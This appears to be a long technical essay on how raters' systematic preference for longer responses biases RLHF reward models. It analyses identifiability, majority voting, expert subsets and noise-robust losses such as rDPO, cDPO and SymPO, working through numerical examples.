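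These reversals do little harm if s is the same on every pair, since the response that wrongly wins is then at most 0.51 worse. But if raters turn to length because they can't judge the substance, s will be highest where the substance is hardest to assess, as with the two answers about storing passwords. At s = 0.4, the longer response can be up to 1.61 worse and still win the majority. Once s reaches one half, it wins the majority however bad it is.

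For one of their guarantees, Sun and colleagues assume that a rater is right at least half the time at every gap in true quality. The rater with s = 0.2 meets this condition on average. At a true gap of 0.1, this rater picks the better response 62% of the time when it is the longer one and 42% when it is the shorter one, which averages 52%. To keep the majority right, the condition has to hold separately for pairs in which the better response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter, not just on average.

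### More pairs make the wrong answer more precise

Suppose a developer estimates the value of length from pairs of equally good responses, labelled by raters with s = 0.2. The correct value is zero. With n pairs, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is 1/√(0.24n), where 0.24 = 0.6 × 0.4.

| Number of pairs | Estimated bonus | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.16 to 0.97 |
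| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.065 | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.41 | 0.0065 | 0.39 to 0.42 |

The table gives the estimate's expected value in a large sample, though the estimate would vary from sample to sample. The interval includes zero with 50 pairs but excludes it with 1,000, at which point a developer would have good statistical grounds for concluding that length has some value. Beyond about 25 pairs, the bias contributes more to the average squared error than chance does, so nearly all the benefit of adding labels comes from the early ones.

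Im and Grigas reach a similar conclusion for classifiers in general. They compare a classifier trained on noisy labels with the best one available and show that, with high probability, its excess loss on clean data is at most

3Cρ + 4G(n).

Here ρ is an upper limit on ρ₊ + ρ₋, C is the most that flipping a label can change the loss on one item, and G(n) shrinks to zero as the number of examples n grows. The first term doesn't depend on n. This bound is too loose to be a useful forecast. For plain misclassification, C is 1, so with ρ = 0.2 the first term is 0.6, which is worse than guessing.

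Im and Grigas also prove a lower bound for learning methods that use only the noisy labels and make no strong assumptions about them. If the flip rates can depend on both the item and the true label, then for any such method there are cases in which the error stays above a constant proportional to the average noise rate, however large the sample. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that every dataset with directional errors is equally bad.

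### More votes on each pair can make the bias stronger

A common way to clean up labels is to have several people judge each pair and keep the majority choice. This works well for uniform errors. If careful judges would all agree on a pair and each rater errs independently 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong only 10.4% of the time.

With directional errors, the same arithmetic can work against the developer. If the two responses are equally good and each of three independent raters picks the longer one with probability 0.6, the chance that it wins the vote is

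0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The vote turns a 60% preference for the longer response into 64.8%, and the learned bonus rises from 0.41 to 0.61. With 25 raters, the longer response would win about 85% of the time, giving a bonus of 1.7. A vote amplifies whatever most raters do. This helps when the longer response is worse by more than 0.51, since most raters still choose the shorter one. On closer pairs, it makes a small preference for length look like a consensus.

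Keeping all the votes as separate records avoids this amplification, because 60% then stays 60%. It doesn't reduce the bias either.

The calculation also assumes that raters err independently on a given pair. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during annotation distort the labels. If, for example, everyone labels the hardest batch at the end of a long shift, their values of s could rise together. Extra votes would then remove less random error than the formula for independent raters predicts.

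### What a larger pool of raters does cure

When annotators' biases differ, adding new annotators helps more than adding votes from the same ones. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated 60 annotators, each with a personal bonus for responses that carry a given feature, such as a signature with a first name that signals gender and race. Within each of three classes of annotators, the bonuses had a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds. The average bonus of five annotators chosen at random from one class would typically differ from the class average by about 0.36, and the average of 60 by about 0.10. A larger pool therefore averages out most of the individual biases but leaves the bias that the annotators share.

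In the simulation, the average bonus for each feature was about 1. Four simulated annotators voted on each pair, and Ferrara and colleagues trained policies on the votes with ordinary direct preference optimisation. The policies signed with the favoured names about half the time before training and 96% to 99% of the time afterwards. The researchers generated the votes from a formula, so this result shows what training does with a shared bias, but it isn't evidence that real raters have a bias that large.

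Opposed biases partly cancel. For the names that signal race, one class of 20 annotators leaned the other way. The average bonus was 1.13, but on pairs that differed only in the name, the favoured side won at log-odds of only 0.70. The share of votes for a side reflects the average of the raters' probabilities of choosing it, and someone with a strong bias already picks the favoured name nearly every time, so a stronger bias adds few votes. If two-thirds of raters had a bonus of 2 and one-third a bonus of −1, the average bonus would be 1, but the recorded log-odds would be about 0.74. The errors would cancel completely only if the raters who lean one way were balanced by others who lean the opposite way.

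There is little sign of such a balance for length. Ferrara and colleagues also analysed MultiPref, a public dataset with 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators, excluding ties. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won at log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research on large-scale crowdsourced votes in which length was a dominant style factor and controlling for it substantially changed the model rankings.

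These datasets show that a preference for length persists across hundreds of raters or more, but neither finding shows how much of that preference is a mistake. If the longer responses in MultiPref were no better on average, raters would have to be choosing by length alone about 46% of the time to produce a 73% win rate. That seems high, so quality probably accounts for part of the margin.

Sun and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model converges on the true reward, up to an additive constant, as comparisons accumulate. The proof assumes, among other things, that raters have no shared bias. A developer with a poor reward model can reasonably buy more labels when that assumption holds. If raters do share a bias, the bonus the model learns depends on how often they fall back on it (s). Halving s from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the bonus on equally good responses from 0.41 to 0.20. Extra labels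 from the same kind of rater would not produce that reduction, no matter how many were added.

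## Can the errors be detected from the labels alone?

When longer responses win 60% of close comparisons, raters may really value length, or they may be making mistakes that favor it. Both explanations can fit the same choices exactly but imply different rewards, so a developer can't always tell from the choices alone which is correct.

### Two accounts of the same choices

On the error account, length has no value in itself, but hurried raters pick the longer response with probability s and otherwise choose by true reward under Bradley–Terry. If the longer response's true reward is higher by Δ, it wins with probability q = s + (1 − s)σ(Δ). On the taste account, raters value length and make no errors, so the true reward gap is ln(q/(1 − q)), which produces the same q under Bradley–Terry. Both accounts give every choice, and so every dataset, the same probability. More data improves the estimate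 of q, but no test on the choices can tell the accounts apart. The true reward is therefore not identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the observed data doesn't determine it.

Suppose s = 0.2 and two responses differ only in length. The correct reward gap between them is 0 if the error account is true and 0.41 if the taste account is true. At β = 0.5, a gap of 0 leaves the reference model's odds of writing the longer response unchanged, while a gap of 0.41 multiplies them by 2.25.

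Many other accounts also fit, because any probability η that careful judges would prefer the longer response can produce a recorded preference of exactly q. If η is below q, this happens when raters never wrongly reject the longer response but wrongly pick it at a rate of (q − η)/(1 − η). If η is above q, it happens when they never wrongly pick it but wrongly reject it at a rate of (η − q)/η. Limiting the errors narrows the range of η, but not by much. If the two flip rates add up to at most 20%, a recorded preference of 60% is compatible with any η from 50%, where careful judges are indifferent, to 75%, where they prefer the longer response three to one.

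*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a learner who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the outcomes, but sometimes misperceives them. If an option succeeds with probability μ, the learner sees a success with probability uμ + v(1 − μ), where u is the chance of recognising a real success and v is the chance of mistaking a failure for one. Setting u = 1 and v = s gives the formula for q. The learner behaves exactly like an accurate one in a world where the options succeed at those altered rates, so watching only the learner's choices, for however long, gives no evidence about whether the learner is biased.

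The problem is more general than length. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split behaviour into a reward and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into actions, biases included. With a suitable planner, any reward is compatible with any behaviour. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because the simplest ones include absurdities, such as a person who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or a person who wants exactly whatever they do. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar complexity in which the person wants the opposite and reliably fails to get it. These claims depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and the paper deals with sequences of actions rather than labels on pairs. Still, the taste account closely resembles the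 explanation in which a person wants whatever they do. It needs no theory of mistakes, so a preference for simplicity would favour it whether or not it was true.

### Does the Bradley–Terry form help?

Bradley–Terry does add a testable requirement, because log-odds must add up across pairs. Suppose raters with s = 0.2 compare a short, a medium and a long answer that are equally good. The medium answer beats the short one 60% of the time, and the long answer beats the medium one equally often. If these choices reflected a taste for length that followed Bradley–Terry, the long answer would beat the short one 69% of the time. These raters choose it only 60% of the time, so with enough votes on these three answers, the taste explanation would fit visibly worse than the error explanation.

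That conclusion relies on s being the same for every pair. If raters fall back on length more often when the difference is larger, with s = 0.38 for the long answer against the short one, the error account also predicts 69%. The considered preferences of careful people also need not follow Bradley–Terry, since people might prefer the longer answer without caring how much longer it is. A poor fit is therefore evidence against a taste that follows Bradley–Terry, but it isn't proof of errors.

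A good fit to the labels doesn't reveal the errors either. If a rater unknowingly adds a fixed bonus b to the longer response, that response wins with probability σ(Δ + b), where Δ is its true reward advantage. The probability would be the same if length were really worth b. *ABC-Align* (2026) includes a simulated teacher with this kind of bias. The true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the teacher uses weights shifted in a random direction. Its labels are the ones an error-free teacher would give if the shifted weights were correct. The experimenters can measure the bias only because they chose the true weights.

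*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) contrasts rewards learned from preferences with rewards from unit tests or a proof checker. A systematic tilt in a checker's reward means that someone specified the checker badly, since there is a correct outcome to compare the reward with. But a tilt in a reward learned from preferences may accurately reflect what raters chose.

### The limits on any method

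This ambiguity is why the error in the bounds that Im and Grigas prove doesn't vanish as the sample grows. If ρ is the limit on the sum of the two flip rates, the lasting part of their upper bound is 3Cρ. It comes from the difference between a classifier's average loss on clean labels and on noisy ones, which can be as much as 1.5Cρ. Their lower bound shows that for every method that uses only noisy labels, there is a case in which the expected excess error rate is at least ρ/16.

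The proof builds two worlds with different truths and identical noisy labels. Of the three items, a is always positive and c is always negative in both worlds. Item b is positive with probability 1/(2 − ρ) in the first world and (1 − ρ)/(2 − ρ) in the second. With ρ = 0.2, these probabilities are 55.6% and 44.4%, and 10% of b's positive labels flip in the first world, while 10% of its negative labels flip in the second. The recorded labels for b then split evenly in both worlds, so a learner can only guess which answer is right.

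Two assumptions that help when flip rates are constant don't help here. The margin assumption limits how many items can have a true probability very close to one half. Item b satisfies it because its true probability is a fixed distance from one half. The anchor-point assumption requires some items whose true label is certain. Items a and c meet this requirement, so their flip rates can be determined, but the rate for b can differ.

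For plain misclassification, the lasting part of the upper bound is 3ρ, which is 48 times the lower bound, so one method could still do much better than another on a particular dataset. But both bounds are proportional to ρ, so without further assumptions or clean labels, no method can improve on ordinary training by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

### Constant but unknown flip rates

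The problem gets easier if raters favour length at a constant rate. Call the longer response A in every pair, and let raters wrongly reject it at a fixed rate ρ₊ and wrongly pick it at a fixed rate ρ₋. The recorded preference is then

q = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)η.

q rises with η as long as the two rates add up to less than one. The labels therefore show which longer responses careful judges would favour most strongly, but not the value of q at which those judges would be evenly split.

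Bakshi and Maity (2023), in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*, derive where that value lies. If the longer response is truly better in a share p of pairs and wins in a share p′ of the recorded comparisons, careful judges favour it when

q > [p′ + (2p − 1)ρ₋] / (2p).

When p is exactly one half, the unknown ρ₋ drops out and the cutoff is p′, the longer response's average win rate. For any other p, the cutoff depends on ρ₋, so a developer can't determine it from the labels, even knowing p. Bakshi and Maity prove that the best classifier is identifiable only when the two classes are equally common, and they point out that a developer can't tell from noisy labels whether they are.

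Randomly assigning the names A and B would balance the classes, but the length error would no longer be constant. Always calling the longer response A makes the error constant, but p is then the share of pairs in which the longer response is better, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

The uncertainty can be large. In MultiPref pairs where one response was much longer, the longer one won about 73% of the time. The cutoff for those pairs is 50% if raters made no errors, but 73% if the longer response was truly better half the time and the flip rates were constant. The two assumptions give different answers about which response is better for every pair where q is between 50% and 73%.

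### Why three votes can be enough, and when they aren't

Collecting more votes on each pair can solve an identifiability problem that collecting more pairs doesn't. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that if each item's labels are repeated draws that depend on its true class, the problem is identifiable if and only if there are at least 2C − 1 labels per item, where C is the number of classes. A pair has two possible winners, so it needs at least three votes.

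Suppose a large group of response pairs look alike to raters, and one response in each pair is better. If raters make errors that favor length, the longer response might be better in half of the pairs, with raters always picking it when it is better and picking it 20% of the time when it is worse. If raters make no errors and length reflects real quality, the longer response might be better in 60% of the pairs. The longer response wins 60% of single votes in both cases, but collecting three votes per pair produces different patterns.

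| Votes for the longer response | Error account | Taste account |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 50.4% | 60% |
| 2 of 3 | 4.8% | 0% |
| 1 of 3 | 19.2% | 0% |
| 0 of 3 | 25.6% | 40% |

The three unknowns are the share of pairs in which the longer response is better and the two flip rates. The four frequencies add up to one, so they give three independent equations. Two votes give only two equations, and *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that two noisy labels are not enough.

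The calculation assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) states the same condition for its three-label result. Attribute substitution violates this assumption. Suppose that in 40% of pairs the substance is too hard to judge and every rater picks the longer response, while in the other 60% every rater judges correctly. If the longer response is truly better half the time in both groups, it wins unanimously in 70% of pairs and loses unanimously in 30%. A method that assumes independence would estimate that the raters' error rate is zero and that the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, when it is actually better in 50% and the unanimous label is wrong in 20%.

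Adding any number of raters with the same habit would not change this result. The method estimates a hidden cause of the raters' agreement and treats it as the truth, but here their agreement depends partly on which response looks more thorough. Raters without the habit would help if there were enough of them and the developer had some reason to trust them over the majority.

Nguyen and colleagues also propose using the labels of an item's nearest neighbours as a cheaper source of extra labels. In preference data, a pair's neighbours would often have a similar difference in length, so their labels would tend to contain the same error.

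### Anchor points and confidence scores

*Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes that flip rates generally can't be identified without further assumptions, and that the usual solution is to use anchor points and assume flip rates don't depend on the item. In preference data, an anchor might be a pair with an off-topic response, like those Hosking and colleagues planted. Raters got fewer than 3% of those wrong, so a developer who took that as the flip rate for the whole dataset would badly underestimate the errors on pairs like the one about password storage. Anchors that raters find hard would be more informative, but someone with the relevant knowledge has to supply the answers.

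*Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (Berthon, Han and colleagues, 2020) lets the flip rate vary from item to item. The method needs a confidence score for each label, which is the probability that the label is correct. It also needs anchor points and an assumption about which wrong class an error leads to, though this assumption holds automatically when there are only two classes.

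Accurate confidence scores would solve the problem. When two responses are equally good and s = 0.2, a vote for the longer one is right 83% of the time and a vote for the shorter one is always right. The longer response wins 60% of the votes, so its corrected preference is 0.6 × 0.83 = 50%, which is the true preference. But raters would have to be less confident when they choose the longer response. People who substitute an easy question for a hard one tend to be confident in the answer, so they might report 90% whichever response they choose. The corrected preference would then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%, and most of the bias would remain.

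Berthon and colleagues suggest that a neural network's output probabilities can serve as the scores. But a network trained on the same biased choices would learn how likely raters are to pick the longer response, not how likely they are to be right.

### Causal models of the data

Another approach uses the items themselves as evidence. In *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) consider data in which the true label causes the item. For example, a house's number determines what a photograph of its plate looks like. Photographs of the same digit therefore form clusters, which help to reveal the true labels even when many of the recorded ones are wrong.

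In preference data, the two responses usually exist before anyone judges them, and their content determines which one is better. So there is no general reason to expect pairs in which the longer response is better to form their own cluster. An exception is a pair that a developer creates by planting a mistake in one response, but then the developer already knows the true label.

*Rethinking the Value of Labels for Instance-Dependent Label Noise Learning* (Deng, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) comes closer to the present problem. Its model separates an item's content from its style, and lets style affect the recorded label but not the true one. Applied to preference data, this would treat every effect of length or formatting as an error. But for someone who wants a checklist about sleep, the headings are part of what makes the answer good. The model would therefore assume which effects are errors,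 when it was meant to determine this. Like Yao and colleagues' model, it also assumes that the true label causes the item.

### A trusted subset

Im and Grigas conclude that learning under this kind of noise requires either strong assumptions or some clean labels. A modest number of clean labels can be enough to check for one suspected bias. Suppose crowdworkers pick the longer response 60% of the time in a group of pairs, and experts with ample time judge a random 400 of those pairs. If the experts pick the longer response half the time, the 95% confidence interval for their rate is about 45% to 55%, which excludes the crowdworkers' 60%.

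The expert-labelled sample has to include hard pairs, because agreement on easy ones doesn't show how raters behave when they can't judge the substance. The experts also have to be free of the raters' bias, and the senior evaluators in Goldberg and colleagues' trial were not. Hurried experts might repeat the bias instead of exposing it.

### Should a stable preference simply be learned?

One could reasonably object that if people choose the longer answer every time, a developer has no grounds to call that choice an error. Assistants are supposed to serve people's preferences, and a company could use claims of bias to replace its users' taste with its own.

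Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list signs that a preference is genuine: it stays the same over time and under different wordings, predicts what people do, and fits with their related attitudes. Many ratings fail these tests. The researchers compared the scores that the same annotator gave to near-identical exchanges in PRISM, a public dataset of scored chatbot responses. In 20% of these comparisons, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 17% of the ratings for differently worded prompts with the same meaning were more than 30 points apart.

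The less consistent half of the annotators in PluriHarms also rated harm about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent answers therefore need not cancel out, though these results don't establish which group was right and don't concern length.

Consistent choices are only weak evidence that a rater has a settled preference, although inconsistent ones are a reason to doubt it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check. So will a rater who always picks the longer answer because it looks more thorough. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that richer noise models, with separate parameters for annotators and items, are available to absorb such patterns, but they object that different kinds of response need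 different treatment. The same difficulty applies to length. A model can estimate how strongly each rater favors longer answers, but the person who builds it has to decide whether to subtract that tendency as bias or keep it as a real preference.

If an error is a choice that the rater would change with enough time and expertise, a developer can look for errors by providing both. The developer could randomly assign some raters to work at the usual pace and others to take as long as they need and look things up. If the longer response wins 60% of the time in the first group but 50% in the second, most of the preference was error by this standard. If it wins 60% of the time in both, the taste account becomes more plausible, although raters might still lack knowledge that they couldn't find by searching. Expert labels can fill that gap on factual questions, but they are less useful on matters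 of style, because an expert's taste may differ from a user's without either being wrong.

Controlled rewrites, which change only a response's length or layout, can't show on their own whether annotators are making errors or expressing real preferences, since a person who really likes lists would also choose the version with lists more often. Researchers have to combine them with questions that have right answers, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment on tone. Biechy and colleagues find a similar limit in their setting, where an observer who forces a run of failures can identify people who discount evidence against their existing beliefs, but learns nothing about a fixed misperception that affects only successes.

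All these tests trust a slow, informed judgement over a quick one. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, one that can't be derived from observing behaviour. Few raters would reject it for password storage, where they would be glad to learn that the longer answer was insecure. It is less obvious that an hour's thought gives a truer answer than a glance when raters are choosing between a checklist and a single sentence about sleep.

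## Do noise-corrected and symmetric losses remove the errors?

Noise-corrected and symmetric losses are meant to help a model learn the right preferences even when some labels are wrong. They keep the recorded choices but change how the model learns from them. They can work well when errors are uniform, but most treat every pair alike. If annotators' errors favor longer responses, the reward model therefore still learns almost the same bonus for length.

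### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose every label flips with the same known probability ε. Write ℓ(z) for the loss on a pair whose chosen response scores z higher than the rejected one, which in ordinary training is −ln σ(z). The aim is to find another loss, ℓ̃, whose average over the noisy labels equals ℓ on the clean label. If the clean label gives a margin of z, the noisy label gives z with probability 1 − ε and −z with probability ε, so ℓ̃ has to satisfy

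(1 − ε)ℓ̃(z) + εℓ̃(−z) = ℓ(z).

The same must hold with z and −z exchanged. Solving the two equations gives

ℓ̃(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

Natarajan and colleagues introduced this unbiased correction for classifiers in 2013, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied it to direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2024 as robust DPO (rDPO). At ε = 0.1, rDPO weights the loss for the recorded choice by 1.125 and the loss for the opposite choice by −0.125.

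If the dataset records a win for A with probability q, the corrected loss is lowest where

σ(Δ) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Noise-corrected losses exactly undo uniform errors. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, they recover a true reward gap of 1, which ordinary training would shrink to 0.57.

Label smoothing also uses a single flip rate, but in the opposite way. Instead of subtracting some of the loss for the opposite choice, it adds some:

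(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z).

Eric Mitchell proposed this version of DPO, called conservative DPO (cDPO), in 2023. The loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q, so smoothing moves every preference towards 50%. When errors are uniform, this moves the learned gap further from the true gap. In the example with 20% of labels flipped, the learned gap falls from 0.57 to 0.34. Smoothing is still useful because most pairs have only one label, and a flexible model can keep lowering the ordinary loss on such a pair by widening the gap indefinitely. With ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss on such a pair rises once the gap exceeds 2.2.

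### What happens to the bonus for length

The rater who picks the longer response with probability s = 0.2 and otherwise labels correctly flips 10% of labels on average when the two responses are equally good. Suppose a developer somehow learns this rate and sets ε = 0.1.

| Pair | True gap | Recorded preference | Ordinary loss | Unbiased correction | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, A longer | 0 | 60% | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
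| Equally long, A better | 1 | 73% | 1.00 | 1.32 | 0.78 |
| A longer but slightly worse | −0.3 | 54% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The correction increases the length bonus, and smoothing reduces it. But each changes the reward for quality by nearly the same factor as the bonus, so the bonus stays at about 0.4 of the reward for a true quality gap of 1. The longer response therefore still gets the higher reward when it is slightly worse.

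The developer could get much the same effect by changing β, the strength of the KL penalty. With the ordinary loss and β = 0.5, the length bonus multiplies the policy's odds of writing the longer response by 2.25. With the corrected loss and β = 0.625, it multiplies them by 2.26.

This would happen with any ε below one half. On a pair that the model can fit separately, the gap it learns under either loss depends only on q. A longer response that wins 60% of the time through bias gets the same bonus as a response of ordinary length that wins 60% of the time through a true advantage of 0.41. No setting of ε can separate the two cases, because neither loss takes into account why a response won. Neither formula changes which response has the majority, since both leave q on the same side of 50%.

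Xu and colleagues describe these methods by the weight each pair gets during training. If the model currently gives the recorded choice a probability of p, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 1 − p. Smoothing subtracts ε from that weight, and the unbiased correction adds ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.1, smoothing lowers every pair's weight by 0.1 and the unbiased correction raises it by 0.125, regardless of which response is longer.

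This rater makes no errors when the responses are equally long, so on those pairs the correction also adjusts for mistakes that never happened. If one response in such a pair should win more than 90% of the time, the formula gives a target probability above 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows.

The correction would work if the developer knew the right flip rates. If A is the longer response, the true preference for A is η = (q − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). With ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 0.2, a recorded preference of q = 60% becomes a true preference of 50%, which removes the length bonus. But the developer cannot tell from the labels alone that the errors favour length or how often they occur.

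### Losses that don't need the flip rate

Symmetric losses avoid having to choose ε. A loss is symmetric if its values at a margin and at the opposite margin always add up to the same constant K:

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K.

The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), has this property with K = 1, but the ordinary logistic loss does not. The logistic loss's values at z and −z add up to 1.4 when z = 0 and 5.0 when z = 5, because it heavily penalises confident disagreement with the label. If the label is wrong, this penalty pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction. The sigmoid loss never exceeds 1, so one wrong label can have only a limited effect on the model.

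Let R be the average loss on clean labels. If each label flips with probability ε, the average loss on noisy labels is

(1 − ε)R + ε(K − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + εK.

If ε is below one half, any model that minimises the loss on noisy labels also minimises it on clean ones. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) proved this for the loss that counts misclassifications. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) extended it to every symmetric loss.

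However, a symmetric loss discards the size of the reward gap. On a pair that A wins with probability q, the average loss is (2q − 1)ℓ(Δ) plus a constant, where Δ is A's reward advantage. Whenever q is above one half, the average sigmoid loss keeps falling as Δ grows. A 60% majority pushes the gap up less strongly than a 95% majority, but both push it up without limit. If raters prefer the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a symmetric loss treats the longer answer as simply better.

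In practice a reward model gives each response the same score in every comparison, which limits these gaps but doesn't restore the correct order. Suppose a long, a medium and a short answer have true rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Raters with s = 0.2 choose the long answer over the medium one 52% of the time, and the medium over the short one equally often, but they choose the short answer over the long one 55% of the time. No set of scores agrees with all three majorities. If the model can spread the scores widely, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the scores contradict only one of the 52% majorities. The correct order (short, medium, long) contradicts both, so its loss is higher.

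### Can swapping positions reduce one-sided errors to uniform ones?

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies symmetric losses to preference data in a method called SymPO. The flip rate can take two constant values, ρ₊ when the first response is better and ρ₋ when the second is, both below one half. This looks promising for length bias, because if the longer response always comes first, a rater who favours longer responses has exactly two such rates.

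Nishimori and colleagues use the fact that swapping two responses and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged. If a random half of the pairs are swapped, the first response is better half the time, and both flip rates become equal to a weighted average of the original two. For example, if the first response was originally better in 80% of pairs, with ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 0.5, the common rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. They then apply the theorem for uniform errors and conclude that training with a symmetric loss on noisy labels has the same minimiser as training on clean ones.

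That theorem needs the flip rate to be the same on every pair, whereas the lemma in their appendix shows only that the rates are equal on average, given the label. An imagined swap can't make flips independent of a pair's features if they depended on those features before. Writing out the average noisy loss for a symmetric ℓ shows what remains. Apart from a constant, it is

(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × (clean loss) + (ρ₋ − ρ₊) × (average of ℓ(r(first) − r(second))).

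If the order of the responses is unrelated to their features, the last average is always K/2 and has no effect on training. If the longer response always comes first, the last term becomes 0.2 times the average of ℓ(r(longer) − r(shorter)). This term falls as the reward model scores longer responses higher, so the loss still contains the bias.

A single pair of responses can contradict the proposition as stated. Suppose careful judges prefer the longer response 45% of the time. With ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 0.2, both inside the permitted range, raters choose the longer response 56% of the time. Training with a symmetric loss then favours the shorter response on clean labels and the longer one on noisy labels.

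Shuffling the responses before training doesn't make the theorem apply to length bias, because the flip rates then depend on whether the first response is the longer one. The theorem does cover a rater who tends to click on the left, provided the responses appear in random order.

Nishimori and colleagues illustrate one-sided errors with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. They give this annotator flip rates of 0 and 1, but a rate of 1 is outside the range their theorem allows. No loss could correct these errors anyway, because if GPT-4 wins every comparison, the labels contain no information about when its answer was worse. They acknowledge as a limitation that their analysis assumes flips are unrelated to the particular pair and that real preference data often violate this assumption.

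Their experiments flip labels only at random. In the first, a reward model learned to pick the larger of two handwritten digits from 10,000 pairs. With no added flips, accuracy was 89.8% with the logistic loss and 91.2% with the sigmoid loss. With 40% of labels flipped, it fell to 58.3% with the logistic loss and 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. In theory, the logistic loss also preserves the correct order under uniform errors when data are unlimited. The sigmoid loss therefore probably did better because it fit fewer of the individual wrong labels over 100 passes through a small dataset.

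The second experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 pairs from each of two public datasets, Anthropic HH and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. With 40% of labels flipped, the sigmoid loss won 82.1% of comparisons on HH and 60.7% on UltraFeedback, compared with 79.6% and 55.5% for ordinary DPO. Robust DPO was given the true flip rate but scored almost the same as ordinary DPO, at 79.7% and 55.2%. This is less surprising if robust DPO mainly rescales the reward. The sigmoid loss already led by 1.3 points on HH and 3 on UltraFeedback before any labels were flipped, so not all of its lead comes from resisting the added noise.

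If the developer knows the two flip rates, a symmetric loss can correct a bias for length. Ghosh and colleagues prove that weighting the two kinds of label differently is enough. If annotators never flip a vote for the longer response (ρ₊ = 0) but flip 20% of votes for the shorter one (ρ₋ = 0.2), the formula counts each recorded vote for the shorter response 1.5 times. When careful judges are evenly split, the 40 recorded votes in 100 for the shorter response then balance the 60 for the longer one. If the 60% reflected a real preference for length, the same weighting would erase it.

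### Errors that vary from pair to pair

Ghosh and colleagues also consider flip rates that vary between items. Minimizing a symmetric loss still yields a model that is best on clean labels if every flip rate is below one half and some available model has zero average loss on the clean labels. This result is the strongest theoretical reason to hope that symmetric losses might cope with feature-correlated errors.

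The proof works because flips change only the weight of each item in the loss. If item x has flip rate ε(x), the noisy loss is, apart from a constant, the clean loss on each item multiplied by 1 − 2ε(x). A model with zero loss on every item has the lowest total whatever the weights are. If every model makes some mistakes, the weights determine which mistakes add least to the total.

Manwani and Sastry give an example with 16 points that a curve separates perfectly but a straight line does not. On clean labels, the best line misclassifies two points. They then give one of those points a flip rate of 12.5%, so a mistake on it adds 0.75 to the noisy loss, and three other points a flip rate of 40%, so a mistake on any of them adds 0.2. A different line, which gets the first point right and the other three wrong, has a lower noisy loss (0.6 against 0.75), even though it makes four mistakes on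 the clean labels instead of two.

The condition of zero clean loss can fail even when the model is flexible enough. The sigmoid loss never quite reaches zero, but *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) shows that a sufficiently steep version still works if some classifier gets every clean label right. No classifier can do this on preference data with near-ties. If careful judges prefer one answer 55% of the time, any fixed prediction will disagree with at least 45% of their choices. Near-ties therefore make zero clean loss impossible, and they are also where a small bias changes the majority. The paper requires zero clean loss for two unequal constant error rates as well, so near-ties violate its condition in that case too.

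Ghosh and colleagues prove that when the lowest achievable clean loss is small but not zero, training on noisy labels gives a clean loss at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times that minimum, where ε_max is the highest flip rate on any item. This bound is reassuring only when the correct answers are nearly certain. Suppose careful judges choose the response with the higher true reward only 67.5% of the time, so that even the best model disagrees with 32.5% of their choices. With flip rates of up to 20%, the bound allows a model trained on the noisy labels to disagree with 54% of their choices, which is worse than guessing.

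One way to make the theorem apply is to redefine the clean labels. Manwani and Sastry point out that nobody observes the clean dataset, so one may assume that it labels each item with the best possible prediction. For preferences, this means treating the majority choice of careful judges as the only correct label. Zero clean loss is then possible, but every vote against that majority counts as an error, including votes from careful judges.

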